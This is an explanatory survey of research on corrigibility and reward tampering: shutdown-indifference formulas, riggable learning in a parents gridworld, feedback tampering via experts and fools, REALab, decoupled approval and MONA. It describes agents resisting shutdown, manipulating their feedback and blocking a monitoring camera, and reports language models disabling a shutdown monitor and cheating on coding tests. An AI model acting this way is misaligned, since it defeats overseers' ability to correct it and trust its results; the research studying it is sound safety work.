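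Armstrong's 2017 formula partly fixes this by subtracting only (1 − ε) × V(R′), which leaves the agent a small share ε of the value after the switch. With ε = 0.01, the second plan's correction falls to 1,090 and its total to 90, so the agent writes the safety code. If the damage were only 50, the agent would count 0.5 of it and leave the code out to save 1. A larger ε protects the switch better but makes the agent pursue R less faithfully before it. Armstrong proves that for any fixed ε above zero, there are reward functions for which the agent's behaviour before the switch is no longer optimal for R. At ε = 0, an agent would be willing to delete itself and hand over to a successor that pursues R for ever.

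Soares and colleagues found a second fault in their version, which covers a shutdown button that people may or may not press. If the button is pressed, the agent receives the reward it would expect given no press. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected reward is 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected reward given no press is then 10, so the agent gets 10 whichever way the coin lands, twice its original expected reward.

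### Replies to the objection

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) addresses both faults. As *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes it, the agent plans for a world in which someone has set the button to "pressed" and one in which someone has set it to "not pressed", ignoring any effect it has on which of them comes about. In the machinery example, the obedient machines score 99 + 0 = 99 and the others 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent writes the safety code. The arm is useless because it can't change the odds of heads in a world where the button is set to "not pressed".

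Carey and Everitt find that a causally indifferent agent still has no incentive to keep the person properly informed. They conclude that none of the earlier algorithms makes a system accept correction across plausible toy examples. Their own algorithm does, but it requires a definition of when a person should ask for shutdown, which depends on that person's true utility function. They acknowledge that a designer who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it.

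Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) instead adds a penalty term that gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown parts working. The proof that the agent meets all six of his requirements depends on several conditions, including physical design measures and an environment that doesn't make the penalty too hard to avoid.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi argues that no single reward signal can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a class of problems in which, among other things, the agent can replace its own reward with a large constant. He instead ranks goals lexicographically, so a lower-ranked goal counts only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this scheme provably meets the requirements without the agent having to be uncertain about its preferences.

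Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, keeps a single reward but changes what it scores. The agent can first refuse updates to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to give up reward to block them. The transformed reward then scores every action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose a target gives a reward of 10, a tile on the way requests shutdown half the time, a detour to a button that disables the tile reduces the reward by 1, and the bonus is 0.1.

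| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes directly and accepts shutdown. Hudson proved this result for a broad class of goals and tested it in gridworlds, where the transformed agent usually behaved as intended on a task like this one. Agents trained in four other ways almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, although they still cheated on about 90% of tasks. The test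 changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what training on the transformed reward would do.

The basic transformation would not remove the agent's incentive to build machines that ignore shutdown. It scores the agent as if nobody will change its goal, so building those machines still scores 1 higher. Hudson's extension adds a penalty for creating them, assuming that the designer can list the actions that do so. According to a footnote, the transformation doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates in ways that don't reduce the agent's reward, so designers must make tampering reduce it at least slightly.

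*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the problem by leaving aside the repair and preservation of safety measures. It requires that, in specified circumstances, agents shut down on request and don't try to prevent such requests. It allows an agent to encourage a request when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

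### Correcting an agent while it runs

The algebraic repair faces a similar difficulty when people want to step in later. Suppose the child is already a banker and has begun to cheat its customers. If it works openly, there is a 0.9 probability that its mother will notice and tell it to become a doctor. If it hides its accounts, the probability falls to 0.1. With R_B worth 10 and R_D worth 1, the expected reward is 1.9 for working openly and 9.1 for hiding, so the process is riggable and the child hides.

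The repair treats working openly as the default and adds 0.8R_D − 0.8R_B to whatever reward function the child learns after hiding. Both plans are then worth 1.9. But if the mother finds out anyway and tells the child to become a doctor, the child's reward function becomes 1.8R_D − 0.8R_B, which is not what she asked for. The designer also has to know in advance how likely she is to object in each case.

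Armstrong and colleagues write in their conclusion that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it at run time. A process could stay unriggable if corrections came on a schedule and the agent couldn't affect their contents. But people usually correct an agent because of something it has done, so the chance of a correction depends on the agent's policy. To prevent rigging, a designer has to decide in advance how the process will treat every response people might make, including responses to exploits nobody has found yet.

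## The parent gridworld experiments

In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a small grid, where agents find out by trial and error what earns reward. They compared two agents under four assumptions about what the parents would say. The "standard" agent uses the child's original learning process. The "counterfactual" agent uses counterfactual learning, and its default policy is to go straight to the mother.

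### The grid

The grid is four squares wide and three high. The agent starts next to its father, with its mother two squares away on the other side.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | Money | | |
| Middle row | Father | Start | | Mother |
| Bottom row | | Stethoscope | | |

Each turn the agent moves one square north, south, east or west. The episode ends when it reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall. R_B gives 10 for reaching the money and R_D gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Neither gives anything for the other object, and both deduct 0.1 per turn. The paper's wording could mean that the last turn has no deduction, but its totals include one.

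The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. Three kinds of trip matter:

| Trip | Turns | Money under R_B | Stethoscope under R_D | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the object | 1 | 9.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Father first | 3 | 9.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Mother first | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent can also go straight for an object without asking anyone, unlike the child in the one-question version. Armstrong and colleagues give R_B and R_D a probability of ½ each. For the standard agent, taking the money without asking is therefore worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, and taking the stethoscope is worth ½ × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4, whatever its parents would have said.

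The option to ask neither parent can make a process riggable. If both parents are certain to say "doctor", a child that must ask one of them can't change the result. On the grid, the agent can keep the even mixture by asking nobody, so the same ρ is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", asking leads to the same average reward function as not asking, and the process stays unriggable.

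### How the agents learn

The agents learn in two ways. Within an episode, an agent may find out which reward function applies, but it loses this knowledge when the next episode starts. Over many episodes, it learns which moves lead to high reward.

The agent chooses its move based on its position and its belief about its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues allow three beliefs: certainty of R_B, certainty of R_D, and even odds. With twelve squares, that makes 36 states. Three beliefs are enough because, in all four setups, an answer either makes the agent certain of the career or gives it no information. If the father agreed with the mother 80% of the time, the counterfactual agent would need intermediate beliefs.

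The training method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each move, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (1/n) × [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state it led to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the move ends the episode, the maximum is zero. n is the number of times the agent has updated this entry, so each entry is a plain average of all its targets (r plus the maximum) so far. Q-learning often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but the paper does not.

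The agent explores with probability 0.1, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never try the others. Armstrong and colleagues cut each episode off after ten steps, twice as many as the longest useful trip takes. They repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup and plotted the average estimated value of the best policy, with a band of one standard deviation.

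Ordinary Q-learning works here without modification because the agent receives its reward of 10 or 1 on the last move, when its beliefs are already final, and the penalty per turn is the same under both reward functions. In the household robot example, the levers disrupt ordinary Q-learning.

### A mother who says "banker" and a father who says "doctor"

In the first setup, the agent's prior puts all its weight on BD. The standard agent has these options:

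- Take the money without asking: 4.9.
- Take the stethoscope without asking: 0.4.
- Ask the father, hear "doctor" and fetch the stethoscope: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
- Ask the mother, hear "banker" and fetch the money: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

One agent learns to ask the mother. The counterfactual agent is certain of R_B from the start, because the mother would say "banker" if asked, so it goes straight north for a reward of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9.

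The standard agent still has to hear its mother say "banker", and the trip takes four extra turns. Under R_B it scores 9.5 instead of 9.9, and under R_D it would score −0.5 instead of −0.1, so it loses 0.4 whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues call this an example of their theorem on sacrificing reward with certainty, although here the agent loses the reward without any relabelling.

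The update rule shows how an agent that can't plan comes to make this trip. Suppose it wanders to its mother's square by chance and becomes certain of R_B. On later visits to that part of the table, it learns the value of each step back towards the money, and the value then spreads to the steps that led to the mother:

| Belief | Move | Value once learned |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of R_B | Start to money | 9.9 |
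| Certain of R_B | Column 3 to start | 9.8 |
| Certain of R_B | Mother to column 3 | 9.7 |
| Even odds | Column 3 to mother | 9.6 |
| Even odds | Start to column 3 | 9.5 |

The last entry eventually exceeds 4.9, the estimate for going north at once. The agent has learned that moving east from the start is followed by more reward. This happens because the trip changes which function scores the money, but nothing in the table represents a wish to change the reward function.

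### Two parents who say "doctor"

In the second setup, the agent is certain that both parents would say "doctor". For the standard agent, asking the father is now worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and asking the mother is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Going north without asking is still worth 4.9, so the agent takes the money and asks neither parent.

R_D is correct according to the mother's answer, and the money earns nothing under R_D, so the standard agent's real score is −0.1. The counterfactual agent starts out certain of R_D, goes south and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. In a plot of the agents' own estimates, the standard agent still comes out ahead, with 4.9 to the counterfactual agent's 0.9.

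Armstrong and colleagues say that the standard agent "knows" what it would hear but avoids checking. This describes the prior and the best policy fairly well, but it is less accurate about how Q-learning finds that policy. An agent that happens to go north in its first episode immediately gets an estimate of 4.9 for that move. If its other estimates started at zero, it would keep choosing north except when exploring, and it might rarely meet a parent. The same early behaviour would appear in the other three setups, but more training there teaches the agent to ask, while here it confirms that asking is a bad idea.

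The paper doesn't include the case in which both parents are certain to say "banker", but the same arithmetic applies. The standard agent would ask its father and then take the money, scoring 9.7. Going straight to the money would score 9.9 under the reward function it was certain to learn. The trip therefore lowers its score by 0.2 without helping it avoid an unwelcome answer.

### Four equally likely families

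In the third setup, BB, BD, DB and DD each have a probability of ¼. This is the case in which the standard agent's process is unriggable but influenceable. If the agent asks its father, it gets 9.7 half the time and 0.7 half the time, an average of 5.2. If it asks its mother, it gets 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0. It learns to ask its father because he is nearer.

By the mother's answer, the father's advice is often wrong:

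| Environment | Father says | Agent fetches | Correct function | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | banker | money | R_B | 9.7 |
| BD | doctor | stethoscope | R_B | −0.3 |
| DB | banker | money | R_D | −0.3 |
| DD | doctor | stethoscope | R_D | 0.7 |

The average is 9.8 / 4 = 2.45, less than half the nominal value of 5.2. The counterfactual agent asks its mother, follows her answer and averages 5.0.

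The standard agent does worse here than one that asks neither parent. Judged by the mother's answer, taking the money at once scores 9.9 in BB and BD and −0.1 in DB and DD, an average of 4.9. The father's answer doesn't predict the mother's in this set of environments, so following it sends the agent to the less valuable object half the time.

The counterfactual agent gains much less from asking. Visiting its mother is worth 5.0, only 0.1 more than going north without asking. If each turn cost c instead of 0.1, the visit would be worth 5.5 − 5c and going north 5 − c, so the agent would ask only if c were below 0.125. At a cost of 0.2 per turn, it would become a banker without asking, for 4.8. The standard agent would still ask its father, because it values asking him at 5.5 − 3c, or 4.9. These thresholds follow from the paper's setup by arithmetic.

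Armstrong and colleagues report that both agents learn these policies slowly. One likely reason is the small margins. Another is that an agent that currently favours going north rarely tries anything else. If it explores by picking evenly among the four directions, it moves east from the start in about one episode in 40, and it needs a second move east to reach its mother.

Averaging also keeps early errors in the estimate. Suppose the first target for moving east is −0.1, because the agent hasn't learned anything about the next square, and every later target is the correct 5.0. After ten updates the estimate is (−0.1 + 9 × 5.0) / 10 = 4.49, still below the 4.9 for going north. It passes 4.9 only after more than 50 updates. The real targets would be noisier and would improve gradually, but a single early error is enough to cause a long delay when the best option is ahead by only 0.1.

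### Parents who agree

In the last setup, BB and DD have probability ½ each. Either parent's answer now reveals the mother's, so the learning process is uninfluenceable and is the same for both agents. Both agents ask the father and act on what he says, and their expected reward is ½ × 9.7 + ½ × 0.7 = 5.2.

The counterfactual agent asks its father here even though its default policy is to go to its mother. The default policy determines which career is correct, and the agent finds out which one that is as efficiently as it can.

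The results for all four setups are:

| Parents | Agent | What it learns to do | Nominal value | Value by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of BD | Standard | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Certain of BD | Counterfactual | Takes the money at once | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Certain of DD | Standard | Takes the money at once | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Certain of DD | Counterfactual | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 | 0.9 |
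| Equal odds on all four | Standard | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Equal odds on all four | Counterfactual | Asks the mother, follows her answer | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Equal odds on BB and DD | Both | Ask the father, follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

### Making the father's answer correct

The last column scores both agents by the mother's answer because Armstrong and colleagues stipulate that the counterfactual learning process is the correct one. The counterfactual agent is trained to maximise that score, so if its training succeeds, other agents can at best tie with it.

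The paper doesn't try another default, but the effect is easy to calculate. If the default policy were to go west twice, which takes the agent to its father and then into the wall, the father's answer would be correct. The standard agent would behave as before, because the default plays no part in its learning process.

| Parents | Standard agent, by the father's answer | Counterfactual agent with the father as default |
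|---|---|---|
| Certain of BD | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Certain of DD | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Equal odds on all four | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Equal odds on BB and DD | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When all four families are equally likely, the standard agent now earns its full nominal value. It asks its father because he is nearer, and he happens to be the right person to ask. The agent that followed its mother would average only 2.25 by this measure, scoring 9.5 in BB, 0.5 in DD and −0.5 in each of the other two.

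In BD, the counterfactual agent now goes south and scores 0.9. With the mother as default, the same move would have scored −0.1. The standard agent still visits its mother and takes the money, which now scores −0.5.

The failures in the first two setups don't depend on which parent the designer trusts. In BD, the trip to the mother reduces the reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, and in DD both parents would say "doctor", so an agent that takes the money is wrong by either standard. The loss with equal odds, however, exists only if the mother's answer should count and the father's shouldn't. The grid still shows that the standard agent chooses its adviser by distance, so it reliably gets the right career only when the right adviser is the nearer one.

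### What the agents had to work out for themselves

A reader can work out every number above by hand. With 36 states and known rules, a programmer could compute the best policies exactly, without any training. Q-learning adds evidence that a simple learner, with no model of its parents and no ability to plan, can learn the same manipulative policies that an ideal planner would find.

The experiments gave the agent much of what would be hard to obtain elsewhere. The programmers wrote the learning process, so the agent's belief changes automatically when it enters a parent's square. They also fixed the set of possible families and the odds of each. In BD and DD, the counterfactual agent starts with the correct reward function in its state, so it faces an ordinary task with a known goal. In the other two setups, it only has to accept a decisive answer. It never has to work out from experience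 what its mother would have said in a situation that didn't happen, which is the hard part of counterfactual learning outside a grid.

No humans took part in the experiments. The parents are squares that return a fixed answer, so the agent can't mislead, tire or threaten them. It can steer its learning only by choosing which parent to ask first or by not asking. The grid has no equivalent of the chess agent that swaps its goals, so the experiments don't cover that more serious kind of influence.

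The paper's abstract describes a "one life" approach, in which an agent learns and acts in a single stretch. The training is easier than that because the agent replays the same short episode many times and can discover by accident that a trip to its mother is worthwhile. An agent with only one episode would have to predict this or carry over habits from similar situations. The agent also stores a separate value for each state, which is possible only in a very small world. Agents in larger worlds usually estimate values with a neural network, which might find these policies more slowly or find different ones, but the experiments don't test this.

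In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah argued that the agent in the grid, like the robot in his bananas example, learns to trick its update rule because training improves its actions but doesn't change the rule. He suggested training both, roughly as in assistance games, where an agent tries to maximise a person's reward function without being sure what it is. Such an agent has a reason to seek informative answers, because they help it do well under the true function. He added that this approach still goes wrong if the prior or the update rule inside the game is mistaken.

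In the gridworld, his suggestion still requires choosing a parent. If the true career is whatever the mother would say, an assistance agent with the right prior behaves exactly like the counterfactual agent. If it is whatever the father would say, the assistance agent behaves like the counterfactual agent with the father as default.

### Code and later work

Neither version of the 2020 paper links to code, and there seems to be no public implementation or independent rerun of the grid, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. The grid should be easy to rebuild, since the paper gives the layout, rewards, beliefs, exploration rate and learning rate. It doesn't give the starting estimates, so a programmer would have to choose them. That choice could change how quickly the agents learn but, given enough exploration, shouldn't change their final policies.

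Later work has extended the theory instead. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tries to unify several earlier proposals, including the counterfactual approach. It treats many of them as cases involving a "delicate" state, a part of the world that a designer doesn't want the agent to have an incentive to control. In reward tampering, the delicate state is the reward function. This places the parents' grid in a wider family of problems but adds no new results for it.

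Armstrong and colleagues suggested applying learning methods to common benchmark problems, and to extended versions of them, to see how general the pitfalls are. A useful smaller first step would be a grid in which the parents' answers are correlated but not identical, so that the counterfactual agent has to infer the mother's answer from the father's. This would require adding beliefs between certainty and even odds to the 36-state design, and it would begin to test the inference that the original experiments left out.

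## Fixes for feedback tampering in other small environments

The agent in the parents' grid can choose whom to ask, but it can't alter the answer. Other researchers, most of them at DeepMind, have studied agents that can corrupt the feedback they learn from and looked for learning methods that would remove the incentive to do so.

Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering. They distinguish it from rewriting the program that calculates the reward, and from fooling that program's input, as a robot would if it stuck a picture of a finished task in front of its camera. They also distinguish it from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a loophole in a badly written reward function without tampering with anything. Feedback from people while the agent runs is a remedy for gaming, but it gives the agent a chance to tamper with the feedback.

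### The expert and the fool

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. In the feedback version, the user is equally likely to like or dislike each kind of object. Each turn, every object in the goal area adds 1 to the reward if the user likes it and subtracts 1 if not. The agent can visit an expert, who reports the user's tastes correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. Its reward model, the rule that turns feedback into a reward function, treats every answer as correct.

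Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach. After visiting the expert, the agent brings in only what the user likes, which earns 1 per turn on average. After visiting the fool, it brings in both and records a reward of 2 per turn. The user's real score for both objects averages 0, since each is as likely to lose 1 as to earn 1. The process is riggable because a visit to the fool always leads to the same reward function and a visit to the expert does not.

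An appendix works through a smaller version. The user wants diamonds, an expert tells the agent so at the start, and the agent then acts twice. An attempt to find a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, and an attempt to pick up a rock always succeeds. The agent can also ask the fool, who in this version always answers "rock". The agent earns 1 for each item that matches the latest answer it was given. Looking for diamonds twice earns 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 on average, while asking the fool and then picking up a rock earns 1, so the agent asks the fool.

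By the same rules, an agent with n actions left and a probability q of finding a diamond on each search expects nq from searching and n − 1 from asking the fool first. Even if it finds a diamond in nine searches out of ten, it expects more from asking the fool first when it has more than ten actions left. Longer episodes favor tampering because the agent uses one action to tamper and benefits on every action after that.

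### Reading incentives off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for events, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for its rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

To check for a tampering incentive, a designer follows the arrows from a decision, through the feedback, to a reward. In the fool's case, the agent asks the fool, who answers "rock", and rocks now earn reward. The agent may gain by controlling the answer because it changes the reward directly.

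Suppose the user's tastes alone determine the reward. The agent asks the expert, hears "diamond", decides to look for diamonds and finds one. The answer affects the reward only through the agent's later decision, so the agent has reason to seek an informative answer but not to steer the expert towards a particular one.

The method shows whether a path exists but not how much the agent could gain along it, so Everitt and colleagues claim only that an ordinary agent with a reward model "may" have an incentive to tamper. For example, an agent whose reward model did not depend on feedback would have no such incentive.

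### Sticking to the current reward function

The simplest design scores every future plan by the reward function the agent has inferred so far. An agent that has heard "diamond" scores a plan to ask the fool and then collect a rock at 0, because rocks earn nothing under its current reward function.

This works only if the agent plans as if its reward function will never change. In a variant of the grid, the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their feedback. If the agent foresees that new feedback would make it pursue something else, it runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to run, but it may meet either of them by chance, so the designer has to make sure that it is much more likely to meet the expert.

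Such an agent doesn't resist correction, but like the naive agent in *Cake, or death!* it has no motive to seek feedback, and it doesn't protect people's ability to correct it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a machine that makes diamonds and is very hard to stop. The agent can predict that its user will want no more after the first million, but it starts the machine anyway because its current reward function counts every diamond. When the user changes that function, neither the user nor the agent can stop the machine.

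### Two designs that make learning useful

Uninfluenceable reward modelling is the same idea as the 2020 paper's uninfluenceable learning process, with the user's true reward function as the hidden fact the agent must infer. The designer must supply the likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of feedback given the user's tastes and the situation in which the agent receives it.

If the likelihood correctly describes the fool, his approval doesn't change the agent's estimate of what the user likes. Suppose the probability that the user likes rocks is 0.5. The fool would approve of rocks whether or not the user likes them, so the probability is still 0.5 after he approves. If the designer wrongly assumes the fool is right 80% of the time, his approval raises the probability to 0.8, and if the designer treats him as another expert, it rises to 1.

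The agent can't correct a mistaken likelihood from experience, because it never observes the user's true reward function and so can't check whose answers match it. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the likelihood, so that it won't resist corrections from people.

Counterfactual reward modelling is counterfactual learning with a safe policy as the default. It requires less of the likelihood, because an ordinary reward model interprets at face value the feedback that the safe policy would have produced. In the grid, a safe policy might stay in the left half of the map, where it could meet only the expert. An agent that has met both the expert and the fool can work out that the safe policy would have led to the expert's answers and use those.

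The calculation still uses the true reward function, but only to predict the feedback. Two designers who describe the user's tastes differently would get the same agent if their models predict the same answers. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the safe policy to modest ability in a closed simulation. Because that policy generates the imagined feedback, the reward model never receives answers that the agent has tampered with.

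In the small version in the appendix, the four agents value the two plans as follows:

| Agent | Look for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then take a rock |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with a reward model | 0.5 | 1 |
| Agent that sticks to its current reward function | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uninfluenceable, with a correct likelihood | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, with a safe policy that avoids the fool | 0.5 | 0 |

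The three repaired agents behave the same way here because the expert has already told them everything they need. If they had to find the expert first, the agent that sticks to its current function would have no reason to look, while the other two would.

### What the 2019 paper proved and what it left undone

Everitt and colleagues base their claims that these designs remove the incentive on the diagrams, supported by graphical rules from their earlier work. They give pseudo-code for each design and work out the values in the table by hand, but they trained no agents. Their footnote links to a working version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, but there the agent tampers with the reward function by walking over tiles, and there is no expert or fool. They say the next step is to develop practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. They also propose running all three designs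 together and letting them vote on plans or veto one another's.

The simplest design has the agent score plans by the current reward function. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post about the paper, predicts that most model-based algorithms, which plan with a model of the world, would be easy to convert to this design, and that model-free algorithms such as Q-learning may be harder. The paper itself warns that many model-based agents also learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent tampers by accident a few times, a good model will learn that tampering increases reward, and the agent will then plan to do it. To avoid this, the agent has to consult the reward function itself instead of a prediction of its own future rewards.

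The treatment of feedback changed between versions. The August 2019 version, by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, has a separate section on feedback tampering. The peer-reviewed version, which adds Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, examines when tampering is an "instrumental goal", something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Its abstract lists only two kinds of tampering, with the reward function and with its input, so the 2019 text is the better place to start for the expert and the fool.

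### How the two formalisms fit together

Armstrong compares the two frameworks in general, not only their uninfluenceable versions. To translate between them, he splits each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, which carries information about what the reward function is. He also lets reward functions and the learning process ρ apply to unfinished histories.

| Part of the problem | Armstrong and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
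|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | One observation per step | A state and a piece of feedback data per step |
| How experience selects a reward function | The learning process ρ | The reward model |
| What lies outside the agent | The environment | The environment and the user's true reward function |

In a comment, Armstrong noted a difference in emphasis. A designer can define a reward model in many ways, so the rule itself contains a lot of detail. His framework puts all of that detail in ρ, and the only remaining step is to apply ρ.

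Switching to unfinished histories changes the agent's behaviour. The 2020 paper scores an episode by the reward functions it ends with, but Everitt and colleagues' ordinary agent scores each step by whatever function its feedback supports at that step. Under this step-by-step rule, the household robot visited both levers in turn and did both jobs.

The frameworks also differ in how finely they sort learning processes. In the example of the child with equal odds on all four environments, the process is unriggable but influenceable, and its diagram still has a path from the question to the answer to the reward. The arrows don't show that the effects cancel out on average, so the diagram flags every process that the agent can influence in this way, including those it can't rig. This makes it a stricter test, and a designer can apply it before knowing any probabilities.

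### Feedback stored in blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, moved the problem from diagrams into a simulated physical world. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning experiments assume a secure reward signal that always reaches the agent unaltered, so the agent can't tamper with it even if it would gain by doing so. REALab is a platform for building 3D tasks in which all feedback instead has to pass through objects that the agent can touch.

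In one task, the agent collects apples while the distance between two blocks along one axis stores its current reward. A program writes the reward by moving one block, the offset block, to the matching distance from the original position of the other, the base block. The agent reads the reward by measuring the actual distance between the blocks.

Suppose the program writes 1. If the agent pushes the offset block 5 units further out, the reading becomes 6, but the program corrects this the next time it writes. If the agent instead pushes the base block 5 units the other way, the reading also becomes 6, and every later reading is 5 too high, because the program still places the offset block relative to the base block's old position.

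Reward usually both measures an agent's performance and trains the agent, but the platform gives these jobs to different people. An environment designer specifies the true reward, which the agent can't affect, while an agent designer chooses the feedback that the agent learns from and can affect. Experimenters can compare the true reward with the feedback to see how much of an agent's apparent success comes from moving blocks.

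Kumar and colleagues describe the same arrangement mathematically as a corrupt feedback MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action leads from one state to the next.) At each step, the agent acts and also submits a query. It receives

observed feedback = c(next state, query, true feedback)

where c is a corruption function. In the example with the blocks, c adds 5. For a personal assistant, c would be the difference between what its user reports and what the user would have wanted before any manipulation. The assistant might, for example, encourage a dependence on addictive games because that makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

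Kumar and colleagues offer REALab as a unit test that quickly checks whether a training method gives agents a reason to tamper with their feedback. They built it on one of DeepMind's internal simulators, and in their report they mainly describe its design and leave extensive experiments for later work.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In this model, the agent can query its supervisor about a hypothetical action, not only the one it is taking. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) bases a training method on this. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other. The agent then becomes more or less likely to choose the rated action, depending on the rating.

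Suppose an agent can either collect an apple, which the supervisor rates 1, or push a block, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever number the agent reads. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, it reads 1 for collecting and 10 for pushing, and it learns to push. If it draws the two actions separately, with even odds, four cases are equally likely:

| Action taken | Action asked about | True rating | Number the agent reads |
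|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Collect | 1 | 1 |
| Collect | Push | 0 | 0 |
| Push | Collect | 1 | 11 |
| Push | Push | 0 | 10 |

The agent reads an average of (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 when it asks about collecting and (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 when it asks about pushing. Pushing has raised both averages by 5, which preserves the true difference of 1, so the agent learns to collect.

For any policy π, the average reading for a question about action k is

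true rating of k + Σ_a π(a) × (amount that taking a adds to the reading)

The sum runs over the actions the agent might take, and k doesn't appear in it. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, training can raise the probability of one action only by lowering the probability of others, so an amount that is the same for every question has no effect on average. It does make the readings noisier, which can slow learning.

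The agent often doesn't take the action it asks about, so the supervisor has to rate actions by their expected consequences. This feedback, which Kumar and colleagues call value advice, also lets the agent learn from one rating at a time instead of adding up later ones. An agent that summed its later readings would credit its push on the base block with raising all of them.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the method gives the agent the right incentives for a certain class of corruption functions, and they also report that it scales to 3D environments in which tampering is possible. The restriction to a class matters. The argument above assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about, and other kinds of tampering change the result:

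| Effect of pushing on the reading | Average when asking about collecting | Average when asking about pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Replaces it with 10 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Reverses its sign | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 10, but only to questions about pushing | 1 | 5 |

The numbers are calculated from the example. A stuck reading weakens the lesson without reversing it. With a reversed sign, the agent learns nothing if it pushes half the time, and it learns the wrong lesson if it already pushes more often than that. The last row is the most worrying for human supervisors because the agent has persuaded its supervisor that pushing is a good idea. A person can be corrupted this selectively, which is unlikely for a block.

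### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use ratings that look ahead for a different purpose in *MONA* ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"). The agent optimises each step separately, and its score for a step is the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also gets credit for later rewards, so it can learn a long plan whose early steps look harmless and whose purpose the overseer never notices.

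The grid experiments test sensor tampering, where an agent can block the camera that watches it. Suppose a robot should push one box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.02 per turn, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The direct route takes 5 turns and earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the robot first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get two others into the hole in 14 turns and earn 2 − 0.28 = 1.72, so an ordinary agent learns to block the camera.

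Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera gets no credit for the reward from later boxes. Suppose the overseer gives 0.1 to any move that brings a box nearer the hole and nothing to other moves. The first move of the direct route then scores 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, and the first move towards the camera scores −0.02. The robot therefore takes the direct route, even if the overseer never considered that it might block the camera.

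Everything depends on where the approval comes from:

| Overseer's approval | First move towards the hole | First move towards the camera | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | −0.02 | Nothing about where to go |
| 0.1 for moving a box nearer the hole | 0.08 | −0.02 | Push one box in |
| The most reward the robot could still earn after the move | 0.90 | 1.72 | Block the camera |

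The last row of the table includes the penalty for the move itself once. If the overseer approves whatever leads to the most reward, the whole problem returns, because the approval then encodes the plan that the method was supposed to exclude. With no approval at all, the robot can't learn even a five-move task. Between these extremes, performance suffers because a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand gets no more credit than a bad one.

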